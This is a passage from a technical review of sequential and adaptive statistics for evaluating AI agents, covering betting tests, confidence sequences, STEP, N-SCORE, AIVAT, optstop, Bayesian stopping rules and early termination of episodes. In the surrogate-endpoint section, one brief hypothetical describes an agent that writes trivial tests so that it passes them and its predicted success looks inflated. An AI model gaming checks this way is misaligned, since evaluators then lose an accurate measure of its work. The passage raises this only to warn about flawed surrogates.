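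If the true rate is 70%, the multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 make the stake grow fastest. If it is 60%, these bets are too large, and the logarithm of the stake drifts slightly downward, so the evaluator might never detect the improvement. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the evaluator would detect a 60% agent after about 149 episodes on average, but would need about 49 instead of 36 for a 70% agent. The evaluator may also change the multipliers during the evaluation, provided each bet uses only earlier outcomes.

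To compare two agents, the evaluator can run them in pairs. In Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λ if only the new treatment succeeds and by 1 − λ if only the old one does. Pairs with equal outcomes leave it unchanged. If a is the probability that only B succeeds and b the probability that only A does, the stake grows fastest with

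λ = (a − b) / (a + b)

For agents A and B on separate tasks, a = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and b = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so λ is 0.4. With a one-sided α of 0.025, the stake has to reach 40, which takes about 90 episodes per agent on average. If both agents attempt the same tasks and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the best λ is 0.74 and the average falls to about 45. A poor choice of λ can greatly reduce power. In a simulated trial with success rates of 30% and 45%, Sokolova and Sokolov found 72% power with the best value, 0.31, but 59% with 0.50 and 12% with 0.10.

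### Confidence sequences

An evaluator usually wants to know how large a difference is as well as whether it exists. To find out, they can run a separate bet against every possible success rate and keep the rates whose bets have never reached 1/α. The rates kept after each episode form a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value.

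If an evaluator recalculates an ordinary 95% interval at 50 equally spaced looks, there is only about a 68% chance that all 50 intervals contain the true value. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that all the intervals contain it is at least 95%, however many looks there are. The evaluator can therefore stop at any point and report the current interval.

This guarantee makes the intervals wider. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), a study of poker-playing agents, gives a large-sample formula for the width. If the evaluator tunes the interval to be tightest after 100 episodes, it is 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary interval at that point. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the margin of error is then 15 percentage points instead of 10. With the same tuning, the interval after 1,000 episodes is 1.65 times as wide as the ordinary one.

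### STEP, an exact test with a known maximum

Robot trials are also expensive, since someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two policies (the programs that control a robot). STEP allows a look after every pair of trials, but the evaluator must choose a maximum number of trials in advance.

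STEP's risk budget divides the permitted false positive rate among the pairs of trials. All the published experiments used equal shares, so with α = 5% and at most 50 trials per policy, each pair adds 0.1 percentage points. This is a form of alpha spending with a look after every pair.

A computer then works out, before any trial takes place, which results should end the evaluation. The result after n trials per policy is a pair of success counts, and the computer assigns each possible pair a probability of declaring the new policy better. It maximises the sum of these probabilities while keeping the chance of a false positive so far, if the policies are equally good, within the budget released so far. It checks this constraint for a grid of success rates that the two policies might share. The sum and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear program, which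 standard software solves quickly. The solution mostly assigns high probabilities to pairs that would rarely occur if the policies were equal, since stopping there uses little of the budget. The computer then calculates how often each remaining pair leads to each possible result of the next trials, and repeats the procedure for n + 1.

Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with an anytime-valid test and with a method by Tze Leung Lai, which also requires a preset maximum number of trials but relies on a normal approximation. The table shows how many trials per policy each test needed to reach a decision. The last three tasks ran in a simulator.

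| Task | Success rates | Maximum trials | Anytime-valid | Lai | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Clean up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Carrot on plate, more or fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| Carrot on plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | undecided | undecided | undecided |
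| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 500 | 33 | 36 | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 125 | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 417 | 225 |

Across the three simulated tasks, STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy, 29% fewer than the anytime-valid test (554) and 32% fewer than Lai's (578). Most of the reduction came from the cube-stacking task, where successes were so rare that the normal approximation works badly. When the difference between the policies was large, the three tests stopped at nearly the same time. Each number comes from one recorded series of trials, so small gaps between the tests mean little.

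The undecided comparisons show that small differences can be expensive to detect even with a clever stopping rule. If the observed rates for the carrot tasks were the true ones, a reliable decision would take up to about 500 trials per policy. At $100 an episode, comparing two policies would require a budget of about $100,000.

Setting a high maximum number of trials adds only a few trials when the difference turns out to be large. With a maximum of 500 instead of 50, STEP needed 23 trials instead of 19 for the towel task and 13 instead of 8 for the spill task. An evaluator who thinks the budget might grow can therefore plan for the larger budget from the start.

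### Comparisons with partial credit

STEP handles only outcomes scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extends sequential comparison to any score between 0 and 1 with a test called N-SCORE. The test multiplies the stake by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ is the size of the bet, chosen between 0 and 1 from earlier results. If the new policy is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies whatever the distribution of the scores. The test stops when the stake reaches 1/α.

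On simulated pass-or-fail data, N-SCORE needed about 118 trials per policy on average and STEP needed 95, with similar power. N-SCORE needed fewer trials than STEP when it could use partial credit. In recorded data from five simulated robot tasks, each with six to eight levels of credit, N-SCORE used 598 of 2,000 available trials, while STEP used 1,280 on the pass-or-fail results. On five tasks with real robots, N-SCORE used 286 of 500 trials and STEP used 376. A simpler betting method did about as well as N-SCORE with partial credit, which suggests that most of the reduction in trials came from the richer scores rather than the new test.

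As with the office workflows of Shi and colleagues, partial credit measures something different from the rate of finished tasks. On two of the hardware tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the policies differed in average progress, but STEP could not detect a difference in how often they finished the task. N-SCORE's guarantee concerns the chance of declaring an improvement when there is none. One theorem in the paper states it as the chance that a declared improvement is false, which is a different quantity because it also depends on how often new policies are really better.

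### Removing luck from the outcome

Another way to stop sooner is to make each outcome less noisy. AIVAT, a method for evaluating poker players, does this by subtracting an estimate of luck's effect from each result. It needs a value function, which estimates how much a player can expect to win from any position. Suppose the next card has a 25% chance of making a position worth 8 and a 75% chance of making it worth 0, for an average of 2. If the good card arrives, AIVAT subtracts 6 from the player's result, and otherwise it adds 2. The average correction is 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0. The corrected result therefore has the same mean as the original even if the value function is inaccurate, though an inaccurate one removes less noise. AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy is known.

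The method helped to evaluate Pluribus, a poker program that lost money overall against professionals but was stronger than them after the correction for luck. However, the method is easy to misuse. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) fitted the value function to the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating. The corrected results implied that all 14 players had won more than two big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By fitting the value function in other ways, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence that the same players had both won and lost. They conclude that evaluators must fix the value function before seeing the data.

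Li and colleagues relax this rule slightly. In their method, AV-AIVAT, the value function can learn from earlier hands as long as it is fixed before the hand it corrects. The average correction for each hand is still zero, and a confidence sequence on the corrected results remains valid. They applied the method to 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, which cost roughly $0.07 to $0.30 a hand. The correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54.

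How much this shortened the evaluation depended on the confidence sequence. The target was an uncertainty of ±1 big blind per hand. With a sequence valid only in large samples, reaching this took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. With a sequence designed to be exactly valid in small samples, it took only 1.37 times as many.

The exact method has to allow for extreme results that have not yet appeared. If every result lies between −B and B, the half-width of its interval after t hands is at least

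4B × ln(2/α) / t

however small the observed variance is. A player can win or lose at most 200 big blinds in a hand, so with α = 0.05 this is about 2,951/t. Even perfect luck correction could not reach the target before 2,951 hands. The large-sample method has no such floor, and on the corrected results it reached a target twice as strict after a median of 56.5 hands.

The 74-fold saving has a weaker guarantee. In resampled data, the large-sample sequence excluded the true mean in 12.4% of runs with corrected results, above the intended maximum of 5%. The published averages imply a rate of about 2% for uncorrected results, so the comparison favoured the correction. The 1.37-fold figure is not strictly exact either, because the limit of 200 big blinds applies to the original results, and corrected results can exceed it. Li and colleagues proved a limit for corrected results only in Leduc hold'em,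 a very small version of poker.

The floor is much less of a problem for success rates, because the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. For an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, the floor is 74 episodes, which is fewer than the 96 or so that an ordinary interval needs. The floor would matter for agents scored on profit or damage, where rare extreme outcomes make B very large.

To apply such a correction to other agents, an evaluator would have to know the exact probabilities of some random events in the episode and decide in advance which of them to correct for. This is possible if a simulator draws the customer's personality or makes a tool fail at a set rate, but not if a live website changes or a real person replies. The evaluator would also need a value function that estimates the chance of success from each state. Suppose a simulated customer is cooperative in 60% of episodes and hostile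 in the other 40%, and the agent succeeds with 80% of cooperative customers and 30% of hostile ones. The overall success rate is 60%. The evaluator subtracts 0.2 from the score when the customer is cooperative and adds 0.3 when hostile, which reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.18, or by 25%.

That reduction is useful but far smaller than a factor of 54. Poker is unusual because most of the variation comes from the cards, whose probabilities are known. Much of a coding agent's randomness comes from its own choice of tokens. If the developer records the token probabilities, they meet AIVAT's requirement that probabilities be known, but the value function would still have to estimate how each alternative token would have changed the chance of success. No one knows how to do this accurately over hundreds of steps, and estimating it by restarting episodes from saved points would require running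 more episodes.

### Anytime-valid or group-sequential?

When the maximum sample size is known, anytime-valid tests usually have less power than group sequential tests. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials with success rates of 30% and 45%, at most 200 patients per group and a one-sided α of 0.025. With 20 looks, the betting test had 72% power and an O'Brien–Fleming-type test had 86%, although both used almost the same number of patients on average. With five looks, the figures were 69% and 87%. The gap was smaller for larger effects. With 20 looks and a control rate of 30%, it was 24 percentage points for a 10-point effect and 6 for a 20-point effect.

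They also report that the ranking reverses when the evaluator looks after every pair of patients, with 75% power for the betting test and only 10% for the group-sequential test. This result is doubtful. The group-sequential test had a false positive rate of 4.3% even after they recalibrated it to 2.5%, so something went wrong in the calibration. In theory, an O'Brien–Fleming-type test has about 86% power in this design for large samples, even with continuous looks. Frequent looking alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer e-values.

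A better reason to choose a betting test is that the evaluation might continue beyond its planned end. Suppose agents A and B have each run the planned maximum of 93 episodes. If the last look of a group-sequential test falls just short of its threshold, the test has used its whole α, so the evaluator cannot simply add episodes and test again. If the stake in a betting test has reached 12, the evaluator can keep running episodes toward the threshold of 40. If B really is 20 points better, this takes about 29 more episodes per agent on average, or $5,800. However, a betting test limited to the original 93 episodes per agent would have a power of only about 65%, compared with 80% for the O'Brien–Fleming design.

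The option is of little use to a developer with a fixed budget and a release date. It is more useful for a public leaderboard, where other groups may add episodes later, or for a safety test that a regulator might ask to extend. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest running both tests on the same data, basing the decision on the group-sequential test and keeping the e-value as a supplementary record. The evaluator should not declare a difference whenever either test detects one, because the overall false positive rate could then be as high as the sum of the two tests' rates.

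### The link with adaptive clinical trials

Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, show that the two approaches are formally equivalent. After the first stage of an adaptive trial, statisticians can calculate the conditional error, which is the false positive rate still available for the rest of the trial. Under the null hypothesis, the conditional error averages at most α over all possible first-stage results, so dividing it by α gives an e-value. Conversely, multiplying an e-value by α gives a conditional error.

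An evaluator can use this to recover some of the power that betting loses. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of its first 13 episodes, so the stake against a 50% success rate is 1.4¹⁰ × 0.6³ ≈ 6.2. The evaluator then learns that the budget will cover only 20 more episodes. The conditional error is 0.05 × 6.2 ≈ 31%, so the evaluator may run an ordinary test at the 31% level on those 20 episodes as one final batch. An agent with a true rate of 50% would get 12 or more successes 25% of the time, so 12 are enough to reject that rate. An agent with a true rate of 70% would get at least 12 successes 89% of the time. If the evaluator kept betting instead, that agent's stake would reach 20 within those episodes only 77% of the time.

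The overall false positive rate is still at most 5%, provided the evaluator decides on the final batch before running it. But that batch uses up the remaining α, so if the agent gets only 11 successes, the evaluator cannot extend the test again. Brannath and Fischer describe this as the main difference in emphasis between the two approaches. Adaptive designs are meant to use the full α, while e-values usually leave some unused so that testing can continue, and no procedure can fully do both.

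### Episodes clustered by task

The bets above are fair only if, under the null hypothesis, each episode has at most a 50% chance of success given everything observed so far. Repeated episodes on the same task break this condition. Suppose the average success rate over all tasks is 50% and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.67. After one success on a task, the next episode on that task has a 0.5 + 0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 83% chance of success. The expected multiplier is then about 1.27 instead of 1, so the stake tends to grow even though the null hypothesis is true.

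In the extreme case where an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, the false positive rate is at least 25%. Six episodes on a solvable task multiply the stake by 1.4⁶ ≈ 7.5. If the first two tasks are both solvable, which happens in a quarter of evaluations, the stake reaches about 57, well above the threshold of 20.

The remedy is to update the stake once per task. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026) treats each cluster of related outcomes as one observation and updates the evidence only when the cluster is complete. Its general method, which works with ordinary regression estimates, is valid only when there are many clusters. For scores between 0 and 1, an evaluator can get an exact guarantee by averaging each agent's scores on a task and using the two averages as r₁ and r₀ in the N-SCORE formula. But the evaluator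 can then look only after each task, not after each episode. With six episodes per agent on each shared task, detecting the difference between A and B would take roughly 25 tasks on average, which is more than PaperBench contains.

If the estimand is the average success rate over a fixed set of tasks, a simpler solution is to draw a task at random from the set before each episode, allowing repeats. Each outcome is then an independent draw whose mean is that average, so the ordinary bet is valid after every episode. The conclusion does not extend to tasks outside the set. The towel-folding experiment with STEP has a similar limit, because its 50 trials per policy used only five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times.

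The same approach works when the set contains several types of task. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) recommends drawing the types in the proportions that matter for the final use and keeping one confidence sequence for the overall difference. Separate sequences for each type show where an agent is weak and allow the evaluator to change the proportions later, but they need much more data. With J equally common types and equal variances, combining the separate intervals makes the overall interval at least √J times as wide, so four types would need at least four times as many episodes for the same precision.

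## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The tests described so far stop when there is strong evidence for a difference, or when a difference looks unlikely. But many evaluations don't test for a difference. For example, a developer may only want to know how often an agent succeeds, and can stop running episodes once the interval around the estimate is narrow enough to be useful.

A group-sequential test can stop when one agent is clearly better but the size of the difference is still uncertain. Suppose that after 31 episodes per agent, A has 12 successes and B has 26. The ratio z is 3.65, past the first O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 3.471, so the test stops, but an ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from 24 to 67 percentage points. Estimating the difference to within 10 points takes about 177 episodes per agent at the true rates of A and B, and 192 if both agents succeed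 half the time. This is about twice as many as the 91 episodes per agent in the fixed comparison, and the number is nearly the same whether or not the agents differ.

### The simplest rule and its false stops

The simplest rule for one agent recalculates the usual interval after every episode and stops when its half-width is at most h:

1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂) / n] ≤ h

Solving for n gives roughly 3.84 × p(1 − p) / h² episodes. For h = 0.10, that is 96 episodes at a true success rate of 50%, but only 18 at 5% or 95%.

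As written, however, the rule always stops after one episode, because the usual interval has zero width when all outcomes are the same. Requiring at least five episodes doesn't solve the problem. Agent B, with a true success rate of 70%, has a 17% chance of five identical outcomes, in which case the evaluator would stop after spending $500 and usually report a success rate of 100%.

The Wilson interval is much safer. After n identical outcomes, its full width is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), so it takes 16 identical outcomes to narrow the interval to 20 percentage points. The table shows the average number of episodes when the evaluator checks the Wilson interval after every episode.

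| True success rate | Simple formula | Average with Wilson interval | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 24 | $2,400 |
| 50% | 96 | 92 | $9,200 |
| 95% | 18 | 24 | $2,400 |

The evaluator can still stop with an interval that excludes the true success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 2.8% chance of starting with 16 successes, and the evaluator would then report an interval from 81% to 100%. The same absolute width can also be too coarse when the success rate is near zero. Sixteen failures in a row give an interval from 0% to 19%, which fits both an agent that never succeeds and one that succeeds about once every six episodes.

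*Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) shows that stopping when an ordinary interval becomes narrow enough is valid in large samples. The width depends on the variance of the outcomes, which a large sample estimates accurately, so chance has little influence on when the evaluation stops. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) warns that the stated coverage may not hold in small samples, and criticizes an earlier method that assumed it did. Yaacoub, Goldsman and colleagues base their stopping rule on the minimax estimate, (s + √n/2) / (n + √n) for s successes in n episodes, which pulls the observed rate toward one half. If the evaluator uses this estimate in the simple rule above, an evaluation whose outcomes are all identical stops only after 29 episodes.

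### How optstop works

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that applies precision rules to evaluations of language models. The package can run each item, meaning a test question or task, several times. The evaluator groups the items, usually by combination of model and benchmark, and presents them in random order. The package then makes stopping decisions at two levels.

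At the item level, optstop updates a beta distribution for the item's success rate after each attempt and stops repeating the item when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. With pass-or-fail scores and a width of 0.05, this takes about 58 identical outcomes, which would cost $5,800 for one long agent task.

At the group level, a hierarchical model pools the items and estimates their average success rate. The package refits the model periodically and cancels all remaining attempts in the group once the credible interval for the average is narrower than a second chosen width.

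For groups that would take too long to reach the chosen width, optstop has a stabilization rule. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and isn't becoming steeper. At that point, further attempts are adding little precision. The interval may still be too wide for the evaluator's purpose, so the final width belongs in the report.

optstop applies stricter stopping rules when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because an agent that rarely succeeds can fail many times in a row. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and makes the stabilization rule five times stricter. It makes no such adjustment near 100%, since the aim is to avoid missing a capability. An evaluator looking for rare harmful failures would have to score the harm as the "success" to get the same protection.

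### What the validation found

Pilditch tested three types of score (pass or fail, a rubric from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) at low, middle and high performance. Each of the nine combinations had about 200 items with ten attempts each. Pilditch ran every attempt and recorded where optstop would have stopped with a target width of 0.05. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

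The savings were largest for continuous scores, at 93% to 97%, compared with 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores. They also depend on how large the originally planned sample was. When Pilditch took random samples of the same size as optstop's, without any adaptive rule, the average pass-or-fail scores were within 0.017 of the full-run scores. Optstop's main contribution was therefore to find a sufficient sample size, which the evaluator would not have known in advance.

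These items were exam questions and writing assignments, not long agent episodes. The middle pass-or-fail test stopped after 815 attempts, which would cost $81,500 at $100 each. A looser target brings the number of attempts closer to what an agent budget allows. On two easy question sets, widening the target from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the attempts from 238 to 63 on one and from 270 to 24 on the other.

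The caution rule was not tested in any of the nine combinations, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data, with the rule set to apply below 10% instead of the default 1%. At a success rate of 0.65%, optstop without the rule stopped after 120 attempts and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With the rule, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The default setting might not have prevented the early stop, because the 2.7% estimate is above the 1% cutoff.

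In another simulation, the group model's 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample and the model's indirect estimate of the population mean. The second reason probably explains most of it, because the model's interval is for the average over the tested items, while the simulation compared it with the population the items came from. The intraclass correlation ρ was 0.09 and each item had ten attempts, so differences between items contributed as much variance as chance within them. An interval that leaves out half the variance is too narrow by a factor of √2, which would reduce its coverage from 94% to about 82%.

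The gap could be much larger with long agent tasks. If ρ is 0.67 and each task has six episodes, the interval for the tested tasks is about 3.6 times too narrow for the population of tasks, so an evaluator who stops at ±5 points has a margin of about ±18 for the population. An evaluator who wants a conclusion about other tasks should apply the stopping rule to an interval that includes the variation between tasks.

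### Predictive probability

Precision rules stop an evaluation when the current estimate is precise enough. Predictive probability, described earlier as a way to stop for futility, is the chance, given the data so far, that the evaluation would succeed if completed.

Suppose an evaluator plans 20 episodes of one agent and starts with a uniform prior. The evaluator will accept the agent if the final posterior probability that its success rate exceeds 50% is at least 95%, which requires 14 successes. After ten episodes the agent has seven, so it needs at least seven more. The posterior is now a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 4. Averaging over all the success rates in this posterior, the chance of exactly y successes in the next ten episodes is

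P(y) = C(7 + y, y) × C(13 − y, 10 − y) / C(21, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For y = 7, 8, 9 and 10 this gives 19.5%, 18.2%, 13.0% and 5.5%, so the predictive probability is 56%. Treating the observed 70% as the true rate would give 65%, which is too optimistic because it ignores the uncertainty after only ten episodes.

| Successes in first 10 | Needed in last 10 | Posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% | Predictive probability |
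|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 50% | 4% |
| 6 | 8 | 73% | 22% |
| 7 | 7 | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 6 | 97% | 86% |
| 9 | 5 | 99% | 98% |

With eight successes, the posterior probability is already above 95%, but the completed evaluation still has a 14% chance of falling short. If the evaluator stops for futility whenever the predictive probability is below 5%, an agent with a true success rate of 50% has a 62% chance of stopping halfway, which saves $1,000. The chance of accepting an agent with a true rate of 70% falls only from 61% to 59%.

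Stopping early can greatly reduce the sample size. In CALGB 49907, a breast cancer trial described in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026), investigators monitored predictive probability and stopped enrolment at 633 patients instead of 1,800.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Suppose an agent has nine successes and three failures. If the evaluator planned to run 12 episodes, the one-sided p-value against a 50% success rate is 0.073. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third failure, the same results give a p-value of 0.033, because different results would then have counted as more extreme.

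With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds 50% is 95.4% under either plan. For a success rate p, the probability of the observed sequence is p⁹(1 − p)³. The decision to stop there depends only on the outcomes, not on p itself, so it cancels out in Bayes' theorem. This is an example of the likelihood principle, that all the evidence in the data about p is in the likelihood. Sokolova and colleagues therefore argue that a Bayesian can inspect the results at any time without a penalty. Pilditch uses the same argument for optstop's group-level decisions, but accepts that it doesn't strictly apply to individual items, because their prior changes with the data.

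Critics reply that repeated looks still increase false positives. Take an agent whose true success rate is exactly 50%, and declare it better than 50% as soon as the posterior probability reaches 95%. With at most 20 episodes, the false positive rate is as follows:

| When the evaluator looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Only after 20 episodes | 5.8% |
| After 10 and 20 | 8.9% |
| After every episode | 16.5% |

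Four successes at the start are enough to stop, and they account for 6.25 of the 16.5 percentage points.

Both sides are right, but they measure different quantities. The critics measure how often the evaluator wrongly declares an agent better when its true success rate is 50%. The Bayesian guarantee is that at least 95% of the evaluator's declarations would be correct, however often the evaluator looked, if agents' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The two sides disagree about whether to trust that prior. A developer who tests 20 small changes to a 50% agent, none of which helps, would expect about three false successes when looking after every episode.

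A Bayesian can answer that the uniform prior was wrong for small changes. With a prior equivalent to ten successes and ten failures, four successes in a row give a posterior probability of 80% instead of 97%, so the evaluation continues. This is a good answer if the evaluator chose the prior before seeing the results. But to convince a sceptical outsider, who may not share the prior, the evaluator will probably also need to show the false positive rate.

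### Calibrating a Bayesian design

Calibration means adjusting the posterior thresholds until the whole procedure has an acceptable false positive rate. With looks after 10 and 20 episodes, raising the threshold from 95% to 97% means the agent needs 9 successes at the first look or 15 at the second, which lowers the false positive rate from 8.9% to 2.7%.

A Bayesian group-sequential design applies such posterior probability thresholds at each planned look. With flat priors and large samples, it can closely match an ordinary group-sequential design. For three equally spaced looks at agents A and B, a constant threshold of 98.9% corresponds to Pocock's critical value of 2.289, and thresholds of 99.97%, 99.3% and 97.7% at successive looks correspond to the O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. In these cases the Bayesian version mainly changes how the evaluator expresses the result. It makes a practical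 difference when the prior contains real information, or when the evaluator wants a criterion such as a 90% probability that B is at least 5 points better.

More complicated designs require simulation. The evaluator simulates thousands of evaluations with equally good agents, applies the stopping rule to each, and counts the false positives. Repeating this with a real difference between the agents gives the power. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to search for thresholds, which simulates once at every possible look time and stores the posterior probabilities. The evaluator can then try each new set of thresholds on the stored results in less than a second. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the calculations use beta distributions and run on an ordinary workstation, so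 the computing cost is negligible compared with a single $100 episode.

Simulation can also show when a smaller sample reduces power. Sokolova and colleagues calculated Bayesian designs that maximize expected benefit after allowing for the cost of each patient. These designs needed 14 to 26 patients per group on average, compared with 42 to 100 for the alternatives, but their power was substantially lower. Including the required evidence threshold in the calculation recovered some of the lost power.

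FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) allows both approaches to error. The FDA released it as a nonbinding draft in January 2026, and He and colleagues still described it as a draft later that year. The agency asks sponsors to state their success criteria in advance, usually as a minimum posterior probability that the effect exceeds a given size, with a separate criterion for each interim look that could end the trial. If a sponsor calibrates these criteria, the usual limit is a 2.5% one-sided chance of any false positive across the main outcomes. The agency also asks sponsors to submit their simulation code and results under a plausible range of assumptions.

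If the sponsor and the FDA agree that calibration is unnecessary, the justification for the design depends more on the prior, so the sponsor should report the chance of success averaged over a prior, along with other measures of accuracy, and repeat the calculations under other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. The FDA notes that results are especially sensitive to the prior when the sample is small or the first look is early. Both conditions are common when agent episodes are expensive, so an evaluator who skips calibration should report how the decision changes under a more sceptical prior.

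## Ending a single episode early

The designs described so far save money by running fewer episodes. An evaluator can also shorten episodes by stopping the agent once the outcome seems clear or the agent reaches a limit. If the evaluator then records a predicted outcome, the prediction works like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, an early measurement used in place of the final outcome. If the evaluator instead records only that the agent had not yet succeeded, the episode is censored, like the record of a patient who is still alive when a trial closes.

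Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, give the example of a surrogate used in heart attack research, where the peak blood level of a heart enzyme stands in for the damage to the heart. Surrogates save time but have a "notorious history of failures", according to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026). In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. Irregular heartbeats predicted death, but a treatment could reduce them without reducing deaths. A surrogate measured partway through an agent's episode can mislead in the same way. Suppose past agents that passed their own tests halfway through an episode went on to succeed 90% of the time. A new agent that writes trivial tests would also pass them, so its predicted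 success rate would be far too high.

### Predicting the outcome from the first steps

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, predict an episode's outcome using other agents' trajectories (records of their actions and the results) on the same benchmark. They cut each trajectory off after every step and label each partial trajectory with the final outcome. They then train two sets of decision trees on this data, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The inputs include counts of edits and errors, signs of repeated actions, the text of commands and replies, and, where available, overlap with a reference solution. When a new agent runs, *EarlyEval* updates the probabilities of success and failure after each step. It stops the episode and records the predicted outcome as soon as either probability reaches a preset threshold.

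Shi, Sun and colleagues used more than 21,000 trajectories from three benchmarks, including TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. They left out one agent at a time, trained on the others and predicted the missing agent's outcomes. On TerminalBench, they also removed from the training data every trajectory that shared the missing agent's model, or every one that shared its scaffold.

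| Benchmark and threshold | Steps saved | Success predictions that were right | Failure predictions that were right | Average change in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.75 | 63% | 88% | 87% | 4.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, 0.95 | 26% | 94% | 97% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon, 0.90 | 23% | none made | 97% | 0.9 points |
| TerminalBench, new model, 0.90 | 25% | 83% | 89% | 2.1 points |
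| TerminalBench, new scaffold, 0.85 | 18% | 69% | 92% | 2.0 points |

At the 0.95 threshold on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of episodes early and saved about 30% of tokens. The resulting ranking of the 16 agents correlated at 0.991 with the ranking from full episodes, and 13 agents kept the same rank.

A high rank correlation is easier to achieve when agents differ widely, so it is weak evidence that two close competitors are ranked correctly. On TerminalBench, when episodes were stopped early only on predicted failures, the measured success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 1.2 points in the Claude Code scaffold and by 4.6 in OpenHands. Early stopping alone changed the gap between the two scaffolds by 3.4 points. Shi, Sun and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and full episodes for published scores.

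For agents A and B, a 30% saving would allow 130 episodes per agent instead of 91, reducing the standard error of the difference from 7.1 to 5.9 percentage points. A bias of one or two points would matter little compared with that error. However, extra episodes do not reduce the bias, so it could decide the result of an evaluation that uses thousands of episodes to detect a two-point improvement.

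### New agents that fail differently

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a version of EarlyEval's predictor on ten agents that had attempted the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For an agent built on GPT-5 mini, the predictor predicted success in 235 episodes with an average confidence of about 97%, but only 78% of them had succeeded. The roughly 51 false successes could raise that agent's measured success rate by as much as 10 percentage points.

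Errors this large were not typical. After adjusting the predictions for each agent's overall success rate, which an evaluator would not know in advance, Cao found no broad difference in reliability between pairs of agents. Large errors remained in success predictions for GPT-5 mini and failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6. On TerminalBench, the adjusted failure predictions for 27 models were typically within about one point of their stated confidence, but there were too few success predictions for a useful test.

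New tasks can cause overconfidence too. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested another predictor on unfamiliar tasks and stopped episodes when its confidence exceeded 90%. On one of two tool-use benchmarks, only 84% of the predictions that stopped an episode were right. A developer with one new agent cannot tell from average results whether that agent will be an exception. The predictor also needs completed trajectories from the same benchmark, so the developer cannot use it for the first evaluation on a new benchmark.

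### Limiting the number of lost successes

Some developers use a verifier, a model that scores an agent's work after each step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a sequential test of a single episode. The null hypothesis is that the episode will succeed. After each step, the method estimates how probable the scores so far would be in a failed episode and in a successful one, then divides the first probability by the second. A large ratio is evidence that the episode will fail.

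If these probabilities were known exactly, the ratio would be an e-value and the evaluator could stop the episode at 1/α. E-valuator has to estimate them, so it sets the threshold from completed episodes instead. It finds the highest ratio that each successful episode reached at any step, and chooses a threshold that few of them exceeded. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold will stop at most a share α of successful episodes. This requires at least n successful episodes, where

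(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

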